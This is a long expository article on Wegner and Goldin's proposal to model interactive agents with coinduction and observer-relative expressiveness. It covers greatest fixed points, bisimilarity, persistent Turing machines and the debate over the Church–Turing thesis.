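# Coinductive and observer-relative models of agents in incompletely known environments

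## Where the question comes from

In computer science, an agent is a system that takes in information from its surroundings, called its environment, and acts on them. Agents range from simple ones like thermostats to complicated ones like self-driving cars. Each piece of information an agent receives from its environment is called an observation. Hardly any agent knows its environment completely, so a mathematical model of an agent has to represent what the agent does not know. Agents are also difficult to model because many have no natural stopping point. An airline's booking system, for example, answers requests for as long as it runs, so a theory about programs that halt with a result does not fit it well.

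Around 1999 the computer scientists Peter Wegner, at Brown University, and Dina Goldin, then at the University of Massachusetts in Boston, proposed that the right mathematics for agents in incompletely known environments is coinduction, a family of methods for defining and comparing things that never finish. They also held that what an agent is able to do can be stated only relative to whoever or whatever observes it. The proposal combines several ideas, and coinduction might be indispensable to one of them and irrelevant to another.

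### Driving from work to home

In *Paraconsistency of Interactive Computation*, Goldin and Wegner (2002) ask how a car might drive itself across town from its owner's workplace to their home. They want the output to be a series of signals to the car's controls throughout the trip. The open question is what the input should be.

Suppose first that the car gets all its input before it sets off, in the form of a map. Small differences in the road can have large effects on the car's later course, so the map would have to show every pothole and even every grain of sand. Someone could in principle draw such a map if nothing moved, but wind pushes the car and shifts the sand, and other people walk and drive in the car's way. The map would have to include those people's movements, computed before the trip began. Goldin and Wegner regard the assumption that this can be done as fatalism and reject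 it.

If the car has a video camera and computes each signal from the images that have come in so far, nobody has to predict the pedestrian any more. When she steps off the kerb, she appears in the picture and the car brakes.

Goldin and Wegner observe that if the car received a recording of the same road instead of a live camera feed, it would usually go wrong, because what the camera shows next depends on what the car has just done. A world, meaning a complete description of one way the environment could be, must therefore specify what the car would see after every course of action open to it, including those it will never take. Goldin, Smolka and Wegner (2006), in *Interactive Computation*, a collection they edited, accordingly make the environment part of the model. In their model, the environment supplies the agent's inputs and consumes its outputs, and it need not be static or even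 computable, since it may contain people.

A small example shows how much a world must specify. Suppose the car takes three pictures, each showing either a clear road or an obstacle, and steers left or right after the first picture and again after the second. There are 2³ = 8 possible recordings. But a world must specify the first picture, the second picture for each of the two possible first moves, and the third picture for each of the four possible pairs of moves. That makes seven entries, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible worlds. The eight recordings are the only worlds in which steering makes no difference to the pictures.

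Just as a world assigns an observation to each history of actions, an agent assigns an action to each history of observations. In the recent paper *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents*, Vardhan models agents this way and requires, among other things, that a later observation never change an earlier action. The car obviously meets this requirement, since it cannot take back a turn. Goldin and Wegner emphasize this point. A program that searches for a proof can back out of a bad branch and try another, but an agent cannot undo an action, and the branch it gave up may have contained the solution.

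If the car never stops driving, its pictures form a stream, which is an unending sequence. A finite machine can still work with such a sequence. *On Understanding Coinduction* (2012) gives the example of the digits of π. No computer can store them all, but it can store a short program that produces as many as needed, and other programs can compute with the expansion as long as they use only finite pieces of it. A program runs forever if it must compute the whole expansion first. This happens in OCaml, a programming language that evaluates an argument completely before passing it on, where the obvious program for printing the third digit of π never prints anything. The camera's stream differs from the digits of π because nobody has a program that determines the next picture in advance, and that picture depends partly on the car's own steering.

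The driving example is persuasive evidence that a fixed sequence of actions can fail. The car with the camera does better than the car with the map because it has more information and has it in time, but its rule for turning pictures into steering may still be an ordinary fixed program written months before the trip. Goldin and Wegner draw the much stronger conclusion that the nature of computation itself has changed, partly because they reserve the word "algorithm" for procedures that have all their input at the start. Not everyone uses the word that way. In the 2006 collection itself, Susanne Albers writes about "online algorithms", whose input arrives in portions while the rest is still unknown.

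The trip is also an odd motivation for a theory of unending behaviour, because it ends. If the drive never takes more than an hour, finite sequences of pictures are enough to describe it. The booking system is a better example of unending behaviour, though the car better illustrates ignorance.

### The proposal from 1997 to 2006

Wegner opened the argument in 1997 with "Why Interaction Is More Powerful Than Algorithms". He compared an algorithm to a sales contract, which delivers an output in exchange for an input, and an interactive system to a marriage contract, which has to provide for every contingency over the life of the parties. His target was the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which receives all its input before it starts. Goldin and colleagues, who were participants in the debate and not neutral, report that practical programmers praised the article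 and mathematically minded readers attacked it. They credit Robin Milner with noticing by 1975 that algorithms do not express concurrent processes, and Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli with making a similar point in 1980 about systems that never terminate, such as operating systems.

Coinduction became central to the argument two years later. Wegner and Goldin published "Coinductive Models of Finite Computing Agents" in March 1999 and a technical report on the same programme in September. *Mathematical Models of Interactive Computing* (Wegner and Goldin 1999) describes the move from algorithms to interaction as a mathematical extension from inductive to coinductive methods of definition and reasoning. Wegner and Goldin measure an agent's power by observation equivalence, under which two systems count as the same if the observers under consideration cannot tell them apart. The agents are finite,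 but their environments need not be.

Wegner (1999), in a May mailing-list message titled *Expressiveness of interactive computing*, proposed that an agent's expressiveness is relative to its environment and means something only if the agent can exercise it there. A person who never gets a task that requires intelligence has no chance to show any. Similarly, an agent tested only by Turing machines will never display behaviour richer than a Turing machine's, whatever it might do with other testers.

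By 2002 Goldin and Wegner had a general statement about modelling, which they described as "based on greatest fixpoints rather than least fixpoints". A fixed point of a rule is a set that the rule maps to itself. The least one contains only what the rule forces in, and the greatest contains everything the rule does not force out. Goldin and Wegner prefer the greatest because it allows larger domains. Objects built step by step from a finite stock of rules can be listed one after another, but no list contains every infinite stream, even if each item is only a 0 or a 1. An observer can still tell any two different streams apart after watching a finite number of items, because the streams must differ at some particular place.

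Goldin and Wegner discuss this in two short paragraphs of a paper that mainly aims to show that first-order logic cannot capture interaction. They do not ask there whether another definition would also give them the large domains, but one is readily available.

### Three claims that come apart

One might first take from this the mathematical claim that unending behaviour needs coinductive definitions and proofs. Setzer's lecture slides, *Coinductive Reasoning*, give the usual motivation. Early programs ran in batches, with one input and one output, and the structure of a correct program had a bottom, so the program terminated. Most programs now are interactive and may go through an infinite sequence of exchanges. Their structures are not well-founded, meaning that one can keep unfolding them without reaching a base case from which an induction could start.

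So far this is hard to dispute, but the word "needs" is open to question. In his chapter of the collection that Goldin and colleagues edited, Manfred Broy represents an infinite stream as a function that assigns an item to every natural number. That definition covers every infinite stream of 0s and 1s, even though no list can hold them all, and it doesn't use a greatest fixed point. Coinduction may be useful later, in proofs that two systems behave alike, but the size of the domain alone does not make it necessary.

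The *epistemic claim* is that an agent with partial knowledge of its environment should keep open every world that its observations have not ruled out. In the toy example, the car has seen three pictures by the end of its trip. They settle three of the seven entries and leave 16 of the 128 worlds possible. The car has seen everything on its own route, but it still cannot tell what it would have seen on the others.

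Goldin and Wegner come near this claim in 2002 without asserting it. They stress that the environments of interactive systems are neither static nor known beforehand, and infer that an agent must be able to retract earlier conclusions when new data contradict them. This policy differs from accepting only what holds in all the remaining worlds. An agent that does the latter never has to retract anything, provided the true world was among those it started with, because crossing out some worlds cannot make a statement false in the ones that are left. Only agents that go beyond their evidence need retraction, like a driver who assumes that the road around a bend is clear. The epistemic claim is linked to the rest of the proposal by a resemblance. The greatest fixed point keeps whatever the rule does not remove, and the surviving set, the set of worlds still open, keeps whatever the observations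 do not rule out. The resemblance is suggestive, but it is not yet an argument that one depends on the other.

Another claim, the *power claim*, is that interacting agents exceed Turing machines, with an observer setting the standard of comparison. Goldin and Wegner give the drive home as an example of a problem that has an interactive solution but no algorithmic one. Wegner had earlier been slightly more careful. He allowed that an algorithm can specify the drive when a static map settles everything, although an interactive specification is simpler, and that an algorithm fails in principle only when the traffic is unknown beforehand. Critics have been harsh about the power claim, which is supposed to refute the Church–Turing thesis (roughly, that Turing machines can compute whatever any effective procedure can). Aaronson's *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine* dismisses the supposed refutation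 as a simple misunderstanding.

Someone can accept one of the three claims without accepting the others. The digits of π show this for the mathematical claim. A person may insist that this stream can be properly defined only by coinduction, but an ordinary program running on a Turing machine can still generate the digits, and the example involves no environment that anyone could be ignorant of.

The epistemic claim can also be accepted on its own. The trip and the list of 128 worlds are both finite, so the car can rule out 112 of them without computing anything a Turing machine can't. A Bayesian, who then assigns probabilities to the remaining 16 worlds, can accept the claim without knowing about coinduction.

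Holding the power claim alone is less natural but consistent. Someone who does so thinks that a machine with live input can do what a closed machine cannot, but accepts a car that bets on a single likely world, even when it could keep sixteen in play, and switches to another when a picture rules it out. They can also do without coinduction, at least for deterministic machines. Goldin and colleagues describe their own model, the persistent Turing machine, as an endless series of steps. At each step, the machine reads one input, computes one output, and keeps the contents of its work tape for the next step. The output at step *n* therefore depends on the first *n* inputs and no later ones, so ordinary induction on *n* gives the machine's output at every step that anyone will ever observe.

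One can equally well drop this claim and keep the other two. Vardhan, whose agents only interact, attributes computational power to memory. Interacting with an environment does not remove a Turing machine's unbounded tape or give one to an agent with bounded memory. On that view, the car is less powerful than a Turing machine even with its camera running, though it may have ample memory for a list of sixteen worlds.

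## Least and greatest fixed points

Judging the claim that unending behaviour needs coinduction requires knowing what a greatest fixed point is, how to prove things about it, and whether another definition could replace it. The basic theory is short and uses only sets.

### The Knaster–Tarski theorem

Let S be a set, such as the set of states a machine can be in, and let F be a rule that turns every subset X of S into a subset F(X). The rule is *monotone* if adding elements to the input never removes any from the output, that is, if F(X) ⊆ F(Y) whenever X ⊆ Y. A rule that is not monotone may have no fixed point. For example, if S is nonempty, the rule that sends each subset to its complement is not monotone and has no fixed point.

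Call X *closed* if F(X) ⊆ X, so that applying the rule to X never leads outside X. Call X *self-supporting* if X ⊆ F(X), so that applying the rule to X gives back at least every member of X. According to the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a monotone rule always has a least fixed point, written μF, and a greatest one, written νF, and

μF = the intersection of all X with F(X) ⊆ X,

νF = the union of all X with X ⊆ F(X).

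Hasuo (2024), in *Abstract and Concrete Model Checking*, a draft textbook on checking systems automatically, proves the theorem for more general orderings. The proof for subsets is short. Let N be the union of all self-supporting sets. Each self-supporting set X is contained in N, so X ⊆ F(X) ⊆ F(N) by monotonicity. Since this holds for every such X, N ⊆ F(N). Applying F to both sides gives F(N) ⊆ F(F(N)), so F(N) also supports itself, and therefore F(N) ⊆ N. Hence N = F(N). Every fixed point supports itself and is therefore contained in N, so N is the greatest fixed point. The proof for μF is the same with the inclusions reversed.

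Two proof rules follow at once, and Czajka (2019), in *Coinduction*, states them side by side:

Induction: if F(X) ⊆ X, then μF ⊆ X.

Coinduction: if X ⊆ F(X), then X ⊆ νF.

The induction rule generalizes ordinary mathematical induction. Let S be the natural numbers and let F(X) contain 0 and n + 1 for every n in X. A set is closed under F if it contains 0 and contains n + 1 whenever it contains n. By the induction rule, such a set contains every natural number. Coinduction has no base case. To prove that something belongs to νF, one finds a self-supporting set that contains it, even if the members of that set support each other in a circle.

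The two fixed points can differ by a single element. Suppose we add an object ∞ to the natural numbers, with ∞ + 1 = ∞, and keep the same rule. The least fixed point is the set of natural numbers, because the rule does not require ∞. The greatest fixed point also includes ∞, because the rule produces ∞ from ∞ itself. *On the foundations of final coalgebra semantics* (Turi and Rutten, 1998) uses this pair to illustrate how inductive and coinductive data types differ.

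In the version with subsets, however, ∞ had to be in S already. If S contains only the natural numbers, the rule has just one fixed point, so choosing the greatest gains nothing. This matters for Goldin and Wegner's argument from larger domains, because a greatest fixed point of a rule on subsets keeps objects that a least one would leave out, but only if those objects have been supplied first, as Broy's definition does for streams. Turi and Rutten work in category theory, where a construction called a final coalgebra replaces the greatest fixed point and does supply the objects. They also note that final coalgebras exist among ordinary sets, so the construction requires no exotic mathematics.

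### Four states

Suppose a system has four states. States a and b lead to each other, c leads to d, and d leads nowhere. Let F(X) be the set of states that have a successor in X. Start with all four states and apply the rule repeatedly:

{a, b, c, d} → {a, b, c} → {a, b} → {a, b}

The rule first removes d, which has no successor, and then c, whose only successor was d. States a and b stay because each is a successor of the other, so the greatest fixed point is {a, b}. Applied to the empty set, the rule returns the empty set, because no state has a successor in it. The least fixed point is therefore empty.

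The greatest fixed point νF of this rule contains exactly the states from which the system can keep moving forever. Every state with an endless path has a successor that also has one, so all such states belong to νF. Conversely, every state in νF has a successor in νF, and following these successors gives an endless path.

To show that a belongs to νF, it is enough to write down {a, b} and apply the rule once. The set {a} does not work because F({a}) is {b}, so the prover has to think of including b. To show that c does not belong, one starts from the full set and applies the rule repeatedly, which removes c in the second round. Hasuo treats these as two halves of one method, in which a self-supporting set proves membership and a stage of the descending sequence refutes it. He also notes that checking a proposed set takes one application of the rule, but finding a good set is a separate problem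 that the theorem does not help solve.

The removal stops after at most four rounds when there are four states, but with infinitely many states it can continue beyond any finite number of rounds. For example, suppose a state r has infinitely many branches, one of length 1, one of length 2, and so on, each ending in a dead end. After n rounds, the remaining states are those that can take at least n steps. State r remains after every finite round because it has a branch of every length. Each state further along a branch can take only a fixed number of steps, so it is eventually removed. After all the finite rounds, only r remains, and applying the rule once more removes it too.

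Mathematicians number such extra rounds with ordinals, which continue the count past all the finite numbers. *Guarded induction on final coalgebras* (Pavlović, 1998) describes the greatest fixed point as the place where this possibly transfinite sequence stops changing. The sequence must eventually stop changing, because otherwise it would need more distinct subsets of S than exist.

### Bisimilarity and finite tests

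The same machinery can compare two systems. Give each arrow between states a label for the visible step it stands for, such as a request or a reply. Let R be a set of pairs of states, and let B(R) contain the pair (p, q) if

- for every step from p to some p′, there is a step with the same label from q to some q′ with (p′, q′) in R, and
- the same holds with p and q exchanged.

This rule is monotone, because a larger R only makes it easier to find a match. Its greatest fixed point is *bisimilarity*. Two states are bisimilar if each can match the other's visible steps forever. To prove that two states are bisimilar, it is enough to find a self-supporting set of pairs, called a *bisimulation*, that includes this pair. *Origins of bisimulation and coinduction* (Sangiorgi, 2011) reports that bisimulation arose in computer science, modal logic and set theory at roughly the same time.

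Applying the rule repeatedly, starting at depth 0 with all pairs counted as equivalent, gives a series of approximations. At depth n + 1, two states are equivalent if each can match any step of the other so that the resulting states are equivalent at depth n. Equivalence at depth n can also be described by a game of n rounds. In each round, a challenger makes a step from either of the two current states, and a defender must answer with a step from the other that has the same label. The starting states are equivalent at depth n if the defender can last n rounds whatever the challenger does.

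If every arrow of the four-state system is labelled "tick", state d differs from the others at depth 1 because it cannot tick. State c differs from a at depth 2 because a tick leads from c to d, which cannot tick, but from a to b, which can. States a and b do not differ at any depth.

A test of this kind can separate systems that allow exactly the same sequences of steps. Imagine two booking systems. In the first, a customer who has made a request can choose a window or an aisle seat. The second selects one of the two internally when it receives the request, and then accepts only that choice. Both allow a request followed by "window" and a request followed by "aisle", but a test of depth 2 separates them. The challenger makes a request in the second system and reaches the state that accepts only "window". The defender has to make a request in the first system, where the challenger then picks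 "aisle", and the defender has no reply in the second. When systems make hidden choices, a finite test therefore has to be a game of finite length, because a single sequence of inputs and outputs can miss a real difference.

If each state has only finitely many successors, any two states that are not bisimilar can be told apart by such a test of some finite depth. Suppose p and q are equivalent at every depth, and p takes a step to p′. For each n, p and q are equivalent at depth n + 1, so q has a step with the same label to some state equivalent to p′ at depth n. This state might depend on n, but q has only finitely many successors, so one of them, q′, works for infinitely many n. Equivalence at some depth implies equivalence at all smaller depths, so p′ and q′ are equivalent at every depth. The same argument works when q moves first. The pairs that are equivalent at every depth therefore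 form a self-supporting set, and by the coinduction rule all of them are bisimilar.

The pigeonhole step fails when a state can have infinitely many successors. Let p be a state with a branch of n ticks for every n, like r above. Let q have all these branches and also one that ticks forever. If the challenger moves from q into the endless branch and the game has n rounds, the defender moves from p into a branch with at least n ticks and survives. So p and q are equivalent at every finite depth, but they are not bisimilar. In a game with no limit on rounds, the defender still has to choose one branch at the first move. Every branch from p is finite, so the challenger wins by ticking until the defender's branch runs out.

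Two systems can therefore differ even when no distinguishing experiment (a finite sequence of inputs on which they give different outputs) reveals the difference. Wegner and Goldin's observation equivalence also depends on what counts as an observation, since p and q are equivalent under finite tests but not under bisimilarity. Coinduction cannot determine which standard to use, because that choice concerns what observers can do.

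The difficulty may not arise often for the agents that Wegner and Goldin have in mind, because a machine with finitely many internal states can have only finitely many successors to each state. A state of an infinite environment can have infinitely many successors, for example when the number of requests still to be sent is fixed in a single step, with no upper limit. No finite period of observation could show whether an endless series of requests was also possible.

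### Two ways to avoid greatest fixed points

Greatest fixed points have so far done all the work, but there is a mechanical way to replace them. For any monotone rule F on subsets of S, define the *dual rule* G by taking the complement of a set, applying F, and taking the complement again:

G(Y) = S \ F(S \ Y).

A set Y is closed under G exactly when its complement supports itself under F. So the intersection of all sets closed under G is the complement of the union of all sets that support themselves under F. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, μG is therefore the complement of νF. Hasuo proves the same fact for more general orderings that can be reversed in this way.

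In the four-state example, G(Y) is the set of states all of whose successors are in Y. Starting from the empty set, applying G first gives {d}, since d has no successors and meets the condition trivially. It then gives {c, d}, since c leads only to d, and further applications add nothing. This is an ordinary inductive definition of being ruled out, in which a state is ruled out if every state it leads to has been. The greatest fixed point consists of the states that are never ruled out, here a and b. Likewise, two states are distinguishable if one has a step that the other cannot match, or can match only with steps that lead to distinguishable pairs. Bisimilar states are those that this definition never distinguishes.

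Everything that a greatest fixed point on subsets defines can therefore also be defined by using induction and then taking a complement. The induction need not be finite, however. To show that p and q from the ticking example are distinguishable, one must first show that the endless branch is distinguishable from each of the infinitely many finite branches. The difficulty with infinite branching is therefore the same under either definition.

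Despite the duality, the evidence we can have that a state is ruled out differs in kind from the evidence that it is not. Suppose the states are the successive configurations of a running program, and the ruled-out ones are those from which it halts. Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, but there is no general method for confirming that it never will, whether the never-halting configurations are defined as a complement or by coinduction. Treating "not ruled out" as a positive fact also requires assuming that each state either is or is not ruled out, even when nobody can tell which. This assumption is standard in ordinary mathematics but not in constructive logic, on which several proof-checking programs are based, so someone working in constructive logic has a better reason to want coinduction as a principle in its own right.

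Deterministic systems allow an even simpler replacement, which doesn't involve fixed points. If a system receives an input and gives an output at every step, its whole behaviour, seen from outside, is a function f from finite, non-empty lists of inputs to outputs, where f(i₁, …, iₙ) is the output it gives after receiving i₁ to iₙ. For a machine with internal states, f comes from the same step-by-step induction as the outputs of the persistent Turing machine. Conversely, any such f is the behaviour of some machine, for instance one whose internal state is the list of inputs received so far.

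The function f fully describes the system's unending behaviour, although every list it applies to is finite. An infinite run consists of the values of f on longer and longer beginnings of an infinite input. Two deterministic systems behave differently exactly when their functions give different outputs for some list, and that list is a distinguishing experiment. So finite experiments are always enough to distinguish deterministic systems that behave differently, even if the set of possible inputs is infinite.

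The 128 worlds of the driving example are also functions of this kind, with steering movements as inputs, pictures as outputs and a first picture for the empty list. A world has no hidden choices, so the distinction between the two booking systems does not arise inside it. The surviving set, rather than any individual world, represents the agent's uncertainty about which function it faces.

Most of these functions require memory that grows without limit. *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* identifies those that do not. Its main theorem is that a machine with finitely many states can produce a deterministic behaviour if and only if the behaviour gives one output per input, never lets a later input affect an earlier output, and has finite memory. Finite memory means, roughly, that the possible input lists fall into finitely many groups, where lists in the same group lead to the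 same behaviour from then on. All three conditions can be stated without coinduction, but some researchers still choose coinductive methods for behaviour seen purely from outside. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) do so in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, where systems may also respond at random.

### What coinduction saves

The reasons for choosing coinduction over induction are mostly practical. Suppose two machines each receive a stream of 0s and 1s and report after every input whether the number of 1s so far is even. One has two states, "even" and "odd". The other keeps the exact count n. To prove by coinduction that they behave alike, pair "even" with every even n and "odd" with every odd n. An input of 0 changes neither machine's state, and an input of 1 switches the parity in both. Each input therefore takes a pair to another pair in the set, and the outputs agree each time,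 which completes the proof. To prove the same by induction, one shows that after k inputs the two machines are always in paired states. The case k = 0 is immediate, and the step from k to k + 1 is the same calculation. The coinductive proof does not need the variable k or the base case. Both proofs require finding the pairs, which is the only part that takes any thought.

Sangiorgi (2012), in *An Introduction to Bisimulation and Coinduction*, puts the general advantage as having no need of stratification, meaning that one doesn't have to sort the objects into levels before reasoning about them. In definitions this can save more than it did in the parity proof. Czajka gives the example of merging two streams of numbers. Write x : s for the stream that starts with x and continues with s. Then

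merge(x : s, y : t) = x : merge(s, y : t) if x ≤ y, and y : merge(x : s, t) otherwise.

Merging 1, 4, 7, … with 2, 3, 9, … gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, and so on. One could also define the nth item of the result directly, but that definition would have to track how many earlier items came from each stream.

The equation for merge defines merge in terms of itself, but it works because it delivers one item of the result before it refers to merge again. An equation like f(x : s) = f(s) never delivers anything, and every constant function satisfies it. Czajka calls equations of the first kind *guarded* and proves that each has exactly one solution. If we put an arbitrary function f₀ in place of merge on the right-hand side, then put the resulting function there, and so on, the first n items of the result are fixed after n rounds, whatever f₀ was. The proof is an ordinary induction on n, and it doesn't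 have to be repeated for each new guarded equation. Czajka justifies coinductive proofs in a similar way, by showing that converting them into proofs by transfinite induction is routine. This is good evidence that coinduction is not indispensable, at least for anyone who accepts ordinary set theory, and it also explains why people who know how to eliminate coinduction go on using it.

Pavlović finds induction and coinduction more entangled than their symmetry suggests. In his account, people often carry out inductive constructions within sets built by coinduction, and guarded definitions reduce to coinduction only in special cases. In one of his examples, from calculus, a function y that has a power series is represented by the stream of its value and successive derivatives at 0. The differential equation y′ = y with y(0) = a then becomes the guarded equation y = a : y. Its solution is the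 stream a, a, a, …, which represents the function a·eˣ. For more complicated equations, the textbook power-series method calculates each coefficient from the earlier ones, and Pavlović regards this as guarded induction in classical mathematics. Generations of mathematicians used this method without a theory of coinduction, even though its objects are infinite and the procedure never ends.

Coinductive proofs can also become long, because a self-supporting set may need to contain many pairs. *Bisimulation and Coinduction Enhancements* (Pous and Sangiorgi, 2019) reviews roughly 25 years of research on techniques for shortening and simplifying them. Some of these techniques let the proof's author list only part of the set and fill in the rest from known equivalences, under conditions that rule out unsound circular reasoning.

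Convenience of this sort can be considerable without extending what can be computed. A program may run forever on some inputs, so the function it computes has no value there. In *A Coinductive Representation of Computable Functions*, Tang and Pattinson address this by representing numbers as finite or infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. A finite sequence stands for the number of 1s in it, and a 0 marks a step that has produced no information yet. A computation that never ends then has an infinite sequence as its value. The 0s are necessary. Suppose a program that tests whether a number is even could read and write only 1s. Given an endless row of 1s, it would have to answer after reading some number k of them, and it would then give the same answer for k and k + 1. With 0s available, it can keep postponing the answer. The coinductive definitions cover every function that a Turing machine can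 compute, and every function is total. But Tang and Pattinson also translate each definition into the lambda calculus, which has the same power as Turing machines, so the definitions cover no other functions on the natural numbers.

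## Whether an agent's power depends on its observer

Two systems can pass all the same finite tests but differ on a test with no time limit, so whether they count as the same depends on which tests an observer can run. Wegner built this dependence into his definition of an agent's power. He compares machines by the differences they can detect in their environments, while the standard theory of computation compares them by the functions they compute.

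### Power as telling things apart

In his message of May 1999, Wegner considers a class of systems together with a class of environments. Two systems are equivalent for those environments if none of the environments distinguishes them. Likewise, two environments are equivalent for those systems if none of the systems distinguishes them. One system is *more expressive* than another if it distinguishes every pair of environments that the other distinguishes, and at least one more pair.

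For example, a thermometer that shows whole degrees is more expressive than a sensor that shows only whether the temperature has reached 20 degrees. A thermometer and a humidity meter are not comparable, because each tells apart some rooms that the other does not.

Wegner treats an agent's ability to distinguish environments as equivalent to observers' ability to distinguish agents, but one can exist without the other. For example, a recorder that stores every signal but never gives any output distinguishes many environments by what it stores, yet an observer who sees only its outputs cannot distinguish it from an empty box.

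Wegner also infers that a machine that makes finer distinctions can solve more problems, but this doesn't follow. Suppose some environments send numbers and ignore all replies, and we judge machines by their outputs. A machine that copies each number to its output separates any two environments that send different numbers. A machine that reports whether each number is prime gives the same output for 7 and 11. The copying machine is more expressive by Wegner's definition, but it does not determine whether 7 is prime. The definition measures how much information about the environment the machine's output preserves, which is different from what the machine can work out.

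### A hierarchy that counts exchanges

Wegner calls a machine that interacts through a single stream of inputs and outputs a sequential interaction machine, or SIM. He claims that SIMs can make finer distinctions about the physical world than Turing machines, and that machines with several streams can make even finer ones. SIMs lose their advantage over Turing machines if their environments are Turing machines. Wegner suggests that computer scientists overlooked the greater power of real computers largely because they tested them only in such environments.

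Wegner then classifies SIMs by the number of exchanges they can have, where an exchange is one input and one output. SIMₖ is the class of SIMs with at most k exchanges. He claims that SIMₖ₊₁ is more expressive than SIMₖ for every k, and that Turing machines are at the bottom, with k = 1.

His best example uses a machine Mₖ that receives a 0 or a 1 at each step. It prints 1 if the last k inputs were all 1, and 0 otherwise. On the inputs 1, 1, 1, M₂ prints 0, 1, 1 and M₃ prints 0, 0, 1. They differ at the second step, so the input 11 is a distinguishing experiment of length 2. A single input can't distinguish them, because both machines always print 0 at the first step.

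Neither Mₖ nor Mₖ₊₁ can print a 1 before it has received k inputs. After k inputs of 1, Mₖ prints 1 and Mₖ₊₁ prints 0, so the shortest distinguishing experiment has length k. Wegner gives its length as k + 1, which is one too many if the machines start with no earlier inputs, but correct for an observer who arrives after both have received a long run of 1s. Both machines then answer every further 1 with a 1, so the observer has to send a 0 first and then k 1s.

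The hierarchy still holds after the correction. An observer can distinguish Mₖ₊₁ from Mₖ₊₂ with k + 1 exchanges but not with k. Wegner's other example has the same effect and needs no correction. Its machines give no output until the kth exchange, so an observer who stops after k − 1 cannot tell them apart.

The place of Turing machines in the hierarchy depends on what counts as one exchange. If an observer may send the string 11 as a single input and receive the string of replies, it can distinguish M₂ from M₃ in one exchange. An ordinary Turing machine can easily compute the replies to the whole string. The hierarchy measures how often an observer and a system take turns, not how hard the computation between turns is.

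Wegner also values follow-up questions. He compares Kenneth Starr, the prosecutor who investigated President Clinton and could react to his answers, with the members of Congress who sent Clinton a list of 81 prepared questions. Follow-up questions can achieve what no prepared list can. Suppose there are four boxes, each with a start button, a left button and a right button. Pressing start makes two of the boxes show "left" and the other two show "right". Pressing the button that a box has named reveals a hidden digit, which is 0 in one box of each pair and 1 in the other. Pressing the wrong button locks the box permanently. Someone who can react to the display can identify any of the boxes with two presses. But if they have to write down all the presses beforehand, they must choose between left and right blindly. Whichever of the two comes first on the list will lock two of the boxes, and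 no later press can tell those two apart.

Wegner's measure captures this advantage if it compares individual questioners, because the flexible one distinguishes all four boxes, while every fixed list fails to distinguish two of them. But he states his hierarchy for classes of machines, and the advantage disappears at that level. For any two boxes, some fixed list distinguishes them, so the class of all fixed lists distinguishes every pair. The same is true of deterministic systems in general. A flexible questioner who finds a difference between two systems has asked both the same questions up to that point, so a fixed list of those questions would also find the difference.

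### Memory between inputs

A Turing machine that starts afresh for each input cannot behave like M₂, because M₂ sometimes answers a 1 with 0 and sometimes with 1. A persistent Turing machine can, because it has a work tape that keeps its contents between inputs. Goldin, Smolka, Attie and Sonderegger develop the theory of persistent machines in *Turing machines, transition systems, and interaction* (2004) and prove that *amnesic* machines, which lack such a tape, are less expressive. According to *Computation Environments, An Interactive Semantics for Turing Machines* (2012), persistent machines extend computing to "computable nonfunctions over histories rather than noncomputable functions over strings". M₂ fits this description because its answer can be computed from the list of inputs so far but is not a function of the current input alone.

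M₂ needs a memory of only two internal states, one for when the last input was a 1 and one for when it wasn't. So a two-state device can do something that no amnesic Turing machine can, even though amnesic Turing machines can test numbers for primality, which the two-state device cannot do.

A deterministic amnesic machine can also match a persistent one if the user sends the entire list of inputs each time. The machine then recomputes every step from the beginning and gives the latest output. For 1,000 inputs, this takes 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 steps instead of 1,000. Many websites work in a similar way, with a server that keeps no record of its visitors and browsers that send back a record of earlier visits. Whether such a system has memory depends on whether the user or browser that keeps the record counts as part of the agent or part of its environment.

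The 2004 paper also proves that persistent Turing machines correspond exactly to a general class of computable transition systems, which consist of states joined by labelled arrows. The tools for comparing such systems, including bisimilarity, therefore apply to persistent machines. An earlier conference paper with the same title shows that two machines that can make choices can agree on every finite beginning of their possible runs without having the same infinite runs.

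The ticking systems p and q, of which only q can tick forever, differ in just this way, and their difference depends on a choice among infinitely many branches. A persistent machine can make such a choice with a finite program, because a single step can contain a computation of any length. Distinguishing experiments are guaranteed to be finite only under restrictions such as determinism, although Goldin and Wegner wrote in 2002 that they are always finite.

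### The coinductive Church–Turing thesis

The Church–Turing thesis matches an informal idea, the effective procedure, with a formal one, the Turing machine. Wegner proposed a counterpart for interaction. In a mailing-list message titled *Peter Wegner's paper*, Kitada (1999) quotes it from one of Wegner's papers under the name "Coinductive Church-Turing thesis". It matches the informal idea of what finite agents can compute with the formal idea of behaviour that people can specify coinductively and express in axiomatic set theory.

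Read literally, the thesis allows too much. List all computer programs in order, and consider the stream whose nth item is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it never does. Set theory can express this stream. It also has a guarded coinductive definition,

h(n) = b(n) : h(n + 1),

where b(n) is the correct answer for the nth program and h(1) is the whole stream. Yet no program can produce the stream unaided, because Turing proved that no Turing machine can decide which programs halt. One could rescue the thesis by admitting only definitions whose every step a Turing machine can carry out. But then Turing machines set the limit on each step, and coinduction describes only how the steps follow one another.

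The 2004 paper proposes a narrower and more plausible hypothesis, that persistent Turing machines capture the intuitive notion of sequential interactive computation, meaning interaction through one stream. *Topological Interpretation of Interactive Computation* (2019) revisits this hypothesis and proposes a topological model of the environment. The halting stream is not a counterexample, since no persistent Turing machine produces it. Each step of a persistent Turing machine is an ordinary Turing-machine computation, so the hypothesis extends the original thesis from one computation to a series of them and gives no reason to doubt that thesis.

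### Replies to Wegner

Wegner initially presented interaction as a refutation of Church and Turing's hypothesis, claiming in *Tutorial Notes* (1995) that adding input statements to a Turing machine already gives a counterexample. Prasse and Rittgen (1998), in *Why Church's thesis still holds*, answered that his definition of computability differs markedly from the classical one. Ammon (2009), in *Beyond Turing Machines*, quotes their conclusion that Wegner's "interaction machines cannot compute non-recursive functions, so Church's thesis still holds". Recursive functions are the functions a Turing machine can compute, and none of the machines considered so far computes any others.

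In *Are there new models of computation*, a reply to Wegner and Eugene Eberbach, Cockshott and Michaelson (2007) set out what a refutation would need. At the very least, someone would have to settle completely a problem that Turing machines can settle in only one direction. The halting problem is an example, since only the answer "it halts" can always be confirmed by running the program. Cockshott and Michaelson also require that the new system be physically buildable.

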